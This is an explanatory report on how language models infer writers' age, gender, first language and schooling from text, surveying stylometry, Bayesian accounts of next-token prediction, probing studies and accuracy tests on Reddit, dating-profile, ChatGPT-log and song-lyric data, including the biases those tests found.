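# What language models infer about the authors of text, and what this means for writing in a given voice

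## What is an author attribute, and what would it mean for a model to know one?

Attribute inference means predicting facts about a writer, such as age, first language or occupation, from a text that does not state them. Readers do this without effort, and computational linguists have done it with statistics for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often do it too, although their developers trained them to predict text and then to be helpful. These models also write, so this report also covers how a model comes to write in a particular voice and how well that voice fits the person or group it is meant to represent.

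An author attribute is a property of the person who wrote a text, whether or not the text mentions it. Take an invented message to a chat assistant:

> Hi, sorry for long question. Since two years I work nights on the ward and now I must write reflection for my course, but supervisor says it is too "descriptive". My son is 4 and wakes up at 6, so I have maybe one hour. Can you explain me what she wants?

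| Cue | Kind | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| "nights on the ward" | topic | works in a hospital, perhaps as a nurse |
| "reflection", "my course", "supervisor" | topic | is studying for a health or care qualification |
| a son of four | topic | is probably between the mid-twenties and the mid-forties |
| "since two years I work", "explain me" | style | learned English as a second language |
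| "for long question", "write reflection" | style | has a first language without articles, such as Polish or Russian |

The writer says they have a son, so nobody has to infer parenthood. Age and first language are latent, which means that a reader can't observe them directly and has to infer them from other evidence. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky use "latent attributes" in this sense in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*. Some readers would also guess that the writer is a woman, based on who most often works on wards and gets up with small children, not on anything in the grammar. They would be wrong about any father who is a nurse.

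### Topic cues and style cues

Topic cues come from what the writer talks about, and style cues come from how the writer says it. Changing the subject usually removes the topic cues and leaves the style cues. If the same person wrote in about a broken bicycle, they would no longer mention the ward or the son, but they would still leave out articles. Koppel, Schler and Argamon use a blog post as an illustration in *What Can We Know About an Anonymous Writer?*. The writer's jazz competition is a topic cue, and the spellings "sooo" and "rotton" are style cues.

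The line is not always clear. "Reflection", for example, names the subject of the message, but it is also jargon from a particular kind of course. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, draw a slightly different line, between a text's ideas (what the author decided to say, including claims, events and their organisation) and its prose (the words that say it). They count the order of an argument as part of the ideas, though many critics would call it style.

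Researchers care about the difference because a supposed measure of style may actually measure topic. A common way to train a program to recognise style is to have it judge whether two texts share an author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that people return to their favourite subjects, so a program can do well at this by matching subjects. When they used conversation labels to control for content, the program learned representations of style that depended less on topic. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, faced the same problem on the review site Trustpilot, where men most often reviewed computer shops and women most often reviewed pet shops. He kept only the most frequent categories that both groups shared, with equal numbers of examples from each.

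Style is the set of habits in wording, grammar, spelling and punctuation that a writer carries from one subject to the next. Voice is the broader combination of style, outlook and knowledge that makes a text sound like a given person or group. For the writer on the ward, it would include knowing what four in the morning is like there. A topic cue that interferes with measuring style may well be part of the voice.

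### Author profiling before language models

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. In an early example, at the end of the nineteenth century, the American physicist Thomas Corwin Mendenhall compared word lengths in Bacon, Marlowe and Shakespeare. Stylometry has mostly been used for authorship attribution, which means deciding which person wrote a text, traditionally from a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues found that the newest language models can often do this without a list. Author profiling needs no candidates because it tries to identify only which group the writer belongs to. It relies on the observation that different groups of people use the same language differently.

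Blogs gave author profiling its first very large collections of everyday prose labelled with the writer's age and gender. In 2006 Schler, Koppel and colleagues, in *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, analysed tens of thousands of blogs, close to 300 million words, and found that both style and content differed with the blogger's age and gender. Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus* provides blogs by 8,240 people aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 aged 33 to 47, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. In 2007 Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, in *Mining the Blogosphere*, found that the groups differed mainly in how much their writing focused on the outside world or on themselves.

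*Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers turned each document into a list of numbers x, each the relative frequency of one feature. The style features were function words (such as "the", "of" and "I") and parts of speech, grouped into families. The topic features were the 1,000 reasonably frequent words that best separated the groups. The program learned a list of weights W for each group from labelled examples, with one weight per feature, then assigned each new document to the group with the largest sum W·x. The researchers always tested it on documents it had not trained on.

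| Attribute | Baseline | Style features | Topic features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Neuroticism (high or low) | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The style features alone did well against it on all four attributes. Teenagers left the apostrophe out of "dont" and "im", while older bloggers used more prepositions and determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). Women used more personal pronouns, and men used more determiners. Among the topic words, "school" and "bored" marked the teenagers, "apartment" and "office" the twenties, and "husband", "wife" and "children" the thirties and above. The words for that last group show that such a program picks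 up a stage of life, which usually but not always goes with an age. The guess about the age of the parent on the ward has the same weakness.

The 82.3% for native language is the least trustworthy number in the table. The texts were English essays by university students from five countries, and the most predictive topic words included "bulgarian", "czech" and "russia". The students had also written on set topics, and their instructions may have differed by country. Argamon and colleagues attributed the differences in topic words to this set-up. The 65.1% from style is more trustworthy. The style features reflected habits such as Slavic speakers' tendency to omit "the", and in earlier work the group had passed 80% by adding spelling mistakes and other oddities to these features.

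Another reason for caution about the neuroticism result is that it rests on 198 student essays, so each accuracy has a sampling error of three or four points either way. The age task was easier than judging age in real life, because the researchers left out everyone between the age bands. The blog results came from an average of 7,250 words per author, while the message from the ward has about fifty.

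Jurgens and colleagues later showed that the tweets other people sent to a user predicted the user's gender, religion, diet and extroversion at least as well as the user's own tweets did. This was not true for age. Classifiers of this older kind are still in use. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), relatively simple models recovered sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

### How a language model works, in brief

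The profiling programs learned from labelled examples, such as one blogger marked as 16 and another as 35. A language model starts without such labels. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pre-training, developers run it on a huge collection of books, news, code and forum discussions, and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next.

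*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the result by its standard name, a base model. A base model continues documents. Given the message from the ward, it might produce a reply from another forum member or a second message from the same writer. To make an assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then train the model further so that the assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate. This later training is called post-training.

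The model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations are computed anew for each text. What the model has learned about nurses or Polish speakers in general is therefore in its weights, while anything it infers about the writer of a particular text must be represented in its activations.

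### Author, narrator, user and persona

A text can involve several people, and an attribute inferred from it may belong to any of them. The living handbook of narratology, a reference work on the theory of narrative, defines the real author as the intellectual creator of the text (in its entry *Author*) and the narrator as the position inside the text from which the story is told (in *Narrator*). Agatha Christie wrote *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, but its narrator is a village doctor. If a program profiled the novel and output "male, medical training", it would have correctly described the narrator but not Christie.

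Readers build their picture of a narrator from the words alone, and they can do so for any narrative, whether a person or a computer program produced it. They also form a picture of the author of the whole work. The handbook's *Implied Author* (2013) uses the usual term for this picture, "implied author", and notes that it differs from reader to reader, even though it is based on signs in the text. In these terms, attribute inference yields an implied author. Only outside information, such as a recorded age, can show whether the real author matches.

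In a chat, the user is the person who writes to the model, and so is usually the real author of the user's turns, but exceptions are common. The user on the ward might paste in the supervisor's comments, which reflect the supervisor's attributes. Or the user might have a model polish the message before sending it. If the model adds the missing articles but keeps the mention of the ward, the style cues now come from the model and the topic cues from the person. Desai and colleagues treat human ideas in AI prose as a separate category.

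A persona is the character a model writes as, whether or not any real author matches it. The helpful assistant in a chat product is one example. Marks and colleagues stress that this character is distinct from the model that produces its lines, just as Christie's doctor is distinct from Christie. They also propose, with some reservations, that the character's traits largely explain how an assistant behaves.

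### Five things that "knowing" can mean

To say that a model "knows" a writer's first language can mean any of five things. They run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. The attribute is recoverable from the text: some method, human or automatic, predicts it better than a constant guess would.
2. The model can report it when someone asks.
3. A researcher can decode it from the model's activations.
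4. The model uses it: its output would change if the inferred attribute changed.
5. The model can reproduce it, writing new text that reads as if someone with that attribute had written it.

Suppose the writer on the ward grew up speaking Polish. A linguist might infer this from the missing articles, while a model asked about the writer names the wrong language, or declines to guess because its post-training discouraged such guesses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) documents a real gap of this kind. Six models had to match three students' answers to an exam question about happiness with labels giving each student's age (17, 28 or 45) and gender. The 17-year-old had written formally, with careful hedges. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched that answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, whereas DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, did so in 4 of 42 and mostly attributed it to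 the 28-year-old. One model's failure to report an attribute is therefore poor evidence that the text contains no sign of it. The trials don't measure how common such errors are, because they repeat a single text and a model can find the right label partly by ruling out the other two.

A model can report an attribute correctly even if the attribute wasn't in its activations before it was asked. When asked directly, it may write out its reasoning, note the articles and conclude "Polish, perhaps", without having computed this while answering the question about the supervisor. Researchers usually check the activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from them, but a probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

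Even when a probe finds the writer's first language in a model's activations, the model may not use it. The activations encode the words of the message, including the missing articles, so the information can be present as a by-product of reading without changing the advice the model gives. The information may also be of little use. Hovy trained separate classifiers for male and female reviewers and compared them with classifiers that ignored gender. Across three tasks, the average gain was under half a point of F1, a standard accuracy score out of 100, and only 5 of 15 comparisons were statistically significant. These systems were much simpler than today's models, but the same caution applies. To show that a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change the activations or the cues and see whether the answer changes.

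A model can use what it infers about a writer and still be unable to imitate them. It might choose shorter sentences for this writer because of the signs of a second language. But when the writer asks for a draft of the reflection "the way I would write it", it might return either flawless textbook English or mistakes that no Polish speaker makes. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models still struggled to imitate the implicit style of everyday authors, though newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

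The claims are ordered by difficulty, but a later one can hold where an earlier one fails. A model's activations can encode the author's first language even when the assistant declines to name it. A base model given only the first two sentences of the message may well keep leaving out articles, whether or not it could name a language that lacks them.

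## Why would predicting the next word teach a model about the author?

People write differently, so inferring what a writer is like from the words so far can help a model predict the next one. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, frames this in terms of compression, arguing that the shortest description of a text probably includes a description of its author. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, as the essay acknowledges, such as a model guessing someone's job from two sentences. Probability theory gives the argument an exact form, and several experiments have tested parts of it.

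### The next word as a sum over possible authors

Let a stand for a kind of author, such as British or American. The probability of the next word is then

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

where Σₐ means adding up over all the kinds of author. P(a | text) is the belief about the author, meaning how probable it is, given the text so far, that an author of kind a wrote it. P(next | a, text) describes the habits of such authors, meaning how often they would continue this text with this word. The prediction is therefore an average over the habits of every kind of author, weighted by how likely each kind is. If a ranges over individual people, the same formula covers naming the writer, and it also applies when a model is generating text, because each word it writes becomes part of the text so far.

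Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 30% of the writers in a collection are British and 70% are American. "Whilst" is 20 times as common in British text as in American text. When the next word must be "colour" or "color", British writers choose "colour" 95% of the time and Americans 2%. With no evidence about the writer, the probability of "colour" is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.30.

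Now suppose the text contains "whilst". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of British to American by 20, from 3:7 to 60:7. The probability that the writer is British is now 60/67, or about 0.90, and the probability of "colour" rises to about 0.85. If the writer then writes "colour", that word is further evidence that the writer is British.

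| Text so far | Writer is British | Writer is American | Probability of "colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no evidence | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| contains "whilst" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| contains "whilst" and "colour" | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that all Americans have the same habits. But an American who writes "whilst" may be more likely than other Americans to write "colour", so the formula uses P(next | a, text) instead of P(next | a).

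Pre-training rewards a model for making this update, because the update lowers its average loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the invented numbers, a model that ignored "whilst" and stayed at 0.30 would have an average loss of 1.56 bits at this point in the text, compared with 0.60 bits for a model that took the word into account.

The formula is true for any way of dividing up authors, but a division improves the predictions only if the groups have different writing habits and the text gives some sign of which group the writer belongs to. Dividing authors by star sign would presumably not help, because people born in April write much like people born in October.

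The formula also doesn't show how a model arrives at 0.85. The model might have an internal state that stands for a British writer, or it might only have learned that "whilst" and "colour" tend to occur in the same documents. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, found signs of the simpler explanation in T5, an older Google model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences that listed one word with a British or American spelling and had a blank for another. T5 gave the British spelling of the second word a probability of 0.61 after a British spelling and 0.14 after an American one. If T5 had inferred a British writer and knew how British writers spell, this preference should have extended to made-up words with British or American spelling patterns, but it didn't do so reliably. The 0.61 also fell to 0.52 when ten neutral words separated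 the two spellings. By comparison, when a British spelling in T5's training text was followed by another word from the researchers' list, that word had a British spelling about 73% of the time. The researchers found similar limits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that does predict the next word.

### How much does the author matter?

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer direct evidence in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* that authors' habits differ enough to help prediction. They trained a separate small GPT-2 from scratch on each of eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. They gave each model the same amount of text, 643,041 tokens, and stopped training once its loss reached the same threshold. They then measured each model's loss on books held out of training,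 and repeated the whole process ten times with different samples. In every run, each model predicted its own author's held-out book better than the other authors' books. Assigning each book to the model with the lowest loss identified the author correctly every time.

Topic might explain some of this, since Melville writes about whaling and Austen doesn't. To check, the researchers retrained the models on altered texts. Models trained on only the content words reliably learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors, and models trained on only the function words did so for five. When every word was replaced by its part of speech, the number fell to three, and the average effect across authors was no longer statistically reliable. Both subject matter and style therefore helped, and the full text worked better than any altered version. Baum and Thompson both wrote books about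 the land of Oz, yet the models still told them apart and attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as scholars now do.

This task is much easier with whole books than with a chat message, because small differences in loss add up over many tokens. Suppose a model trained on the right author has a loss 0.01 lower per token (an invented figure, using natural logarithms). That difference multiplies the odds in favour of that author by about 28,000 over 1,024 tokens, the size of the chunks that Stropkay and colleagues used, but by less than two over 65 tokens, roughly the length of the message from the ward. A short message reveals much about its writer only if it contains strong cues, such as the missing articles.

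This experiment shows that P(next | a, text) differs between authors. It doesn't show that a single model trained on everyone's writing works out P(a | text), because the researchers had already sorted the texts by author.

Most of what makes the next word predictable is in the preceding words, and measurements on older, smaller models suggest that knowing the author adds only a modest benefit. *Truesight*, by contrast, calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. The measurements use perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) lowered perplexity by 4.7% by combining general representations of words with ones specific to each user. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020), a model that had demographic facts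 about the writers reached a perplexity of 107.7, 13% lower than the baseline's 123.8.

### Inferring the author without labels

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a single model trained on many people's writing sometimes forms approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text while predicting the next word. He also argued that these representations then affect what the model writes.

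He illustrated both with a toy encyclopedia. Each article is a list of statements by a single author, who is one of three types. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The encyclopedia is therefore inconsistent, but any article by an A-type or B-type author is consistent. A model that works out the author's type from the first few statements can better predict the rest of the article.

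Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design of language model) to predict them. A probe read the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. This may be close to the maximum. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, even a perfect observer would be right only about 98% of the time, because some O-type authors would happen to choose all five statements from the same set. When Andreas started the network from its average activations on A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. Training on prediction alone therefore produced activations that revealed the author's type and could be used to control the network's output.

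The toy world makes this easy because the type of author is almost the only thing to learn. For a more realistic case, Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was being positive or negative. It also distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Knowing whether a reviewer likes a product helps to predict the rest of the review. But liking a product is a passing attitude, and the experiment doesn't show that the network tracked anything more lasting, such as the reviewer's age. Andreas says that the experiments he surveys show narrow slices of belief and intention, not general representations of them.

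### A belief that changes with every token

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined more closely what such a belief would look like inside a model. They used hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. If the last two digits were "11", the second must have been the random one, so the next digit has to be 0.

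The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, η, one for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾1, the total probability of x, makes the new beliefs add up to 1. This is the same kind of calculation as the update on "whilst", except that the hidden state can change from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues suggest that different users in the training data could be treated as separate components of the source. A model would then have to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is currently in. They didn't test this suggestion.

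They did test whether small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, represent these beliefs. They trained one on sequences built from three letters, generated by a machine with three hidden states. Since the probabilities of the three states add up to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this machine the points form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-number activations onto the beliefs, and the mapped points formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually over training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared, so the regression had not imposed it on the activations.

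The transformers also kept information that made no difference to the next token. In the 0, 1, random cycle, after either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01" the observer knows where the machine is, while after "10" it could be in either of two places, which matters for later digits. For a machine with many such cases, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between the correct next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The same reasoning applies to authors. "Whilst" may be of little help in predicting the next word, but a model that discards what it suggests about the writer will predict "colour" less well three paragraphs later.

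Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs were present but did not test whether the transformers used them. Their machines also had at most five hidden states and three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens.

### Do large models do this too?

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six ordinary open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear regression could again recover the correct beliefs from the activations, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different belief, the predictions shifted to match it. Substituting a random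 belief did not produce this shift. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs to make predictions, as well as containing information about them. However, the researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well, and they note that the activations might represent something else from which the beliefs can be calculated.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in text closer to ordinary prose than strings of letters. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, which means adding a vector to its activations to change what it writes. The hidden variable was which of eight vectors was active, and it changed about every twenty tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe on the new model's activations identified the active vector 57.7% of the time,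 compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. Some of this success didn't come from learning about the hidden variable, because a model trained on unsteered text also beat chance. Jerpelea says the experiment falls short of full proof, since the variable was planted.

An author's first language should be easier to track in one respect, because it doesn't change every twenty tokens and evidence about it can keep accumulating. But real text has many overlapping hidden variables, and a model has limited room to represent them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that even small transformers carry out only a partial form of Bayesian updating, limited by their architecture. The formula describes an ideal predictor that real models approximate.

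### Are the model's categories the same as ours?

Even an ideal predictor would need to distinguish two writers only if their future words were likely to differ, so it would not need a category called "age". It could treat a 34-year-old nurse and a 44-year-old nurse as the same kind of author, while separating both from a 34-year-old accountant. A more useful category might be "tired people asking for help with coursework in their second language", which includes people of different ages, jobs and nationalities.

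The experiments on hidden states support this concern. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many different hidden Markov models can generate identical data. They expect a transformer to find the smallest description that preserves everything relevant to future tokens, whether or not it matches the labels a person would choose. Jerpelea's eight vectors were unrelated to one another and deliberately hard for a reader to spot, so together they formed a variable with no ordinary name, but the model partly tracked it. Andreas adds that models often settle on the wrong hidden variables when they have to discover them without labels, as decades of attempts to learn grammar this way have shown.

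Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a mathematical argument that seems to point the other way. They write the next-token probability as nearly the same sum, with human-interpretable concepts in place of kinds of author. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's activations are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This would help explain why simple probes often work. But they assume that human-interpretable concepts generated the text, which is the point in dispute. The approximation also requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely, and fifty words from the ward don't determine the writer's age.

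A better reason to expect some overlap is that people write about these categories. They begin sentences with "as a nurse" or "I'm 17 and", and they list their age and country in forum profiles. To predict the number after "I'm", a model has to predict the writer's age, and everything else in the post is evidence about it. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) also shows that demographic categories carry some predictive information. Predictions improved when each group had its own representation of every word, but adding a single vector for each group was no better than ignoring demographics.

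A probe that predicts age from a model's activations may therefore be detecting something correlated with age, such as the stage of life that the bloggers' topic words indicated. To find out which one the model represents, a researcher would need writers whose age is unusual for their stage of life, such as first-year students in their fifties.

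## How well can models tell an author's age, sex or schooling from the text?

Language models can identify an author's age, sex and schooling from text more accurately than blind guessing, but the margin varies greatly from test to test. In these behavioural tests, researchers show a model some text, ask about the author and compare the answer with a label. They don't ask for the author's name or examine the model's activations, so the results are evidence about whether an attribute can be recovered from the text and whether the model can report it. Many published figures are hard to interpret because researchers didn't report how often a blind guess would be right, or because the labels are themselves guesses.

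### Two early tests

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well large language models infer personal attributes from text. The researchers collected real Reddit profiles and asked models about the writers' location, income, sex and other attributes. *SPARC* (2026), a later paper about inferring attributes from transcribed speech, says the collection held 520 profiles, labelled by hand for eight attributes. *Beyond Memorization* reports that a model's first guess was up to 85% accurate, and that accuracy reached up to 95% when any of its top three guesses could count. The top-three score is a fair measure for an attribute like city, but not for one with only two possible answers, since three different guesses would always include the right one.

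In 2024, a smaller, informal experiment asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 similar questions about people who had written profiles on the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The model read about 300 words of each person's profile essays and picked answers from a short list. For age, the options were 30 or under and 31 or over. What the users had said about themselves served as the correct answers.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
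|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Age | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

To check whether the model was simply spotting phrases that gave the answer away, the researchers dropped every profile containing words that indicated the author's gender. Accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. It was lower, at 80%, on essays that students had written on set topics. Those essays were too recent to be in the training data, but they also contained less information about their authors than dating profiles do, so either difference could explain the drop.

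Staab and colleagues found that larger models made better inferences. The dating-profile experiment found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4.

### Base rates and the Brier score

The row for sexual orientation shows why accuracy can't be judged without the base rate, the share of people in each group. About 93% of the daters were straight, so a program that always answered "straight" would be right about 93% of the time without reading anything, but it would never identify a gay or bisexual person.

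GPT-3.5's 67% is far worse than that, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 930 of 1,000 people are straight and 70 are gay or bisexual. A model labels 50 of the 70 as gay or bisexual, but also 310 of the 930. It is right about 670 people, or 67%. The people it labels gay or bisexual are twice as likely as average to be so, which means the labels carry some information. But 86% of those people are straight, so anyone who acted on the label would usually be wrong.

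Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was. The Brier score takes this into account by comparing the probability pₖ that the model gave to each possible answer k with what turned out to be true:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here oₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Researchers average the score over all the texts, and a lower score is better. If a model gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 and "man" 0.2, and the author is a woman, the score is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. If the author is a man, it is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. A 50:50 answer scores 0.50 in either case.

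On the dating profiles, GPT-3.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.27 for gender, compared with 0.50 for a baseline that always gave the proportions in the population. For age it scored 0.53, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.50, even though it was right more often. This can happen when a model is too confident. A model that is right 66% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 90% would score 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong, which averages about 0.56. When the researchers adjusted GPT-3.5's probabilities to match how often it had been right, its Brier score for age improved, while its accuracy hardly changed.

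### Where the correct answers come from

A test's reliability also depends on its labels. If annotators label a profile by reading it, a model earns a point for agreeing with them, whether or not they were right. For example, if the annotator and the model both guess that the writer on the ward in the invented message is a woman, the test counts a success even if the writer is a father. Hand labelling also tends to favour easy cases, because annotators can only label what they can find.

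Relying on what authors say about themselves avoids this problem but raises others. *SPARC* describes RedDust, a collection of more than 300,000 Reddit users labelled from their own statements, such as mentions of their job. People who share these details may write differently from people who don't, and some of them are joking or lying.

Privacy concerns have led many researchers to use synthetic authors. Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles they studied because the contents were sensitive. A widely used substitute, SynthPAI, contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. The labels are certain because they were part of the models' instructions. But a model told to write as a 50-year-old will use whatever it associates with 50-year-olds, and another model may recognise the same associations. SynthPAI's creators checked their conclusions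 against real data, but high accuracy on such texts could still partly reflect stereotypes that the two models share.

Finally, the text may have been in the model's training data. If GPT-3.5 was trained on an OkCupid page with the user's age and gender at the top, it could have recalled them instead of inferring them.

### Real conversations

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided most of these problems. They obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and recorded each person's age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, first removed every message it judged to state the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed the writer's traits from the remaining messages. Llama is unlikely to have been trained on these chats, because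 they were private and took place on another company's product.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of people labelled as women who are women, and recall is the share of women whom the model labelled as women. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. The accuracies below follow from each group's recall and size.

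| Attribute | F1, commonest answer | F1, conventional classifier | F1, Llama | Accuracy, commonest answer | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |

Llama's advantage over a constant guess looks smaller in accuracy than in F1, because a constant guess loses F1 for every group it never names. On gender, Llama was right about ten more people in every hundred than a program that always answered "man". On age, it barely beat a conventional classifier. Country was much easier to infer, but the cues could be obvious. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether place names were removed from the messages Llama read.

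Llama made more errors with some groups than others. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It correctly identified 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis, and when it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124.

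Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations Llama gave with its answers and found four recurring assumptions: that technical questions come from men, that technical skill is Western, that fluent English is American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. All four would be wrong about a 50-year-old Nigerian woman who asks in good English about configuring Linux.

These assumptions also complicate the finding that a small share of a person's messages reveals their gender. For the typical man Llama identified correctly, its answer was right and stable after the first 5% of his messages, the smallest portion tested. For the typical woman, this took 20%. But a program that always answered "man" would also identify every man from his first message, so the figure for men reflects both evidence in the text and Llama's prior assumptions.

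The best evidence on schooling comes from 212 of the Indian participants, who also reported their education. Llama predicted it from their ChatGPT histories with an F1 of 0.78. That score would be less impressive if many of them had the same level of education. A list of the YouTube videos they had watched gave 0.67, so a good part of the 0.78 may come from guessing a common answer.

### Song lyrics and Reddit comments

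In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized open models the lyrics of more than 10,000 songs by solo artists and asked for each singer's gender and ethnicity, with ethnicity defined by six world regions. On samples balanced between the groups, the best model, Mistral-24B, was right 76% of the time on gender and 44% on ethnicity, compared with 50% and about 17% for random guessing. Mistral-24B and two other models identified singers as women too often, whereas Llama labelled too many women as men in the ChatGPT histories.

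Most of the models also leaned towards North America when they guessed ethnicity, although a small DeepSeek model leaned towards Asia. The DeepSeek model's explanations could be incoherent. Given a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba, it mentioned the discovery of gold and the slave trade, linked them to African American history, and concluded that the narrative came from Asia.

Lafargue and colleagues introduced recall divergence to measure how unevenly a model treats different groups. It is the average distance between each group's recall and the average recall, divided by the average recall. A model that recognised every group equally well would score 0. In the ChatGPT histories, recall was 0.50 for women and 0.89 for men. The average recall is therefore 0.695, each group is 0.195 away from it, and the divergence is 0.28. Lafargue and colleagues also used a similar measure that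 takes into account people wrongly assigned to a group. Among the models they tested, Ministral-8B had the strongest ethnicity bias and Gemma-12B was the most balanced.

Lyrics are an awkward test of inference about authors. A singer may not have written the words, and a song's narrator may be a different kind of person from either the singer or the writer. The researchers also translated all the lyrics into English to remove grammatical clues to gender, but this replaced much of the original style with the translating model's. Famous lyrics are also likely to be in training data, which is partly why the researchers chose smaller models. They reported that these models did not recognise lyrics by Makeba or Eminem.

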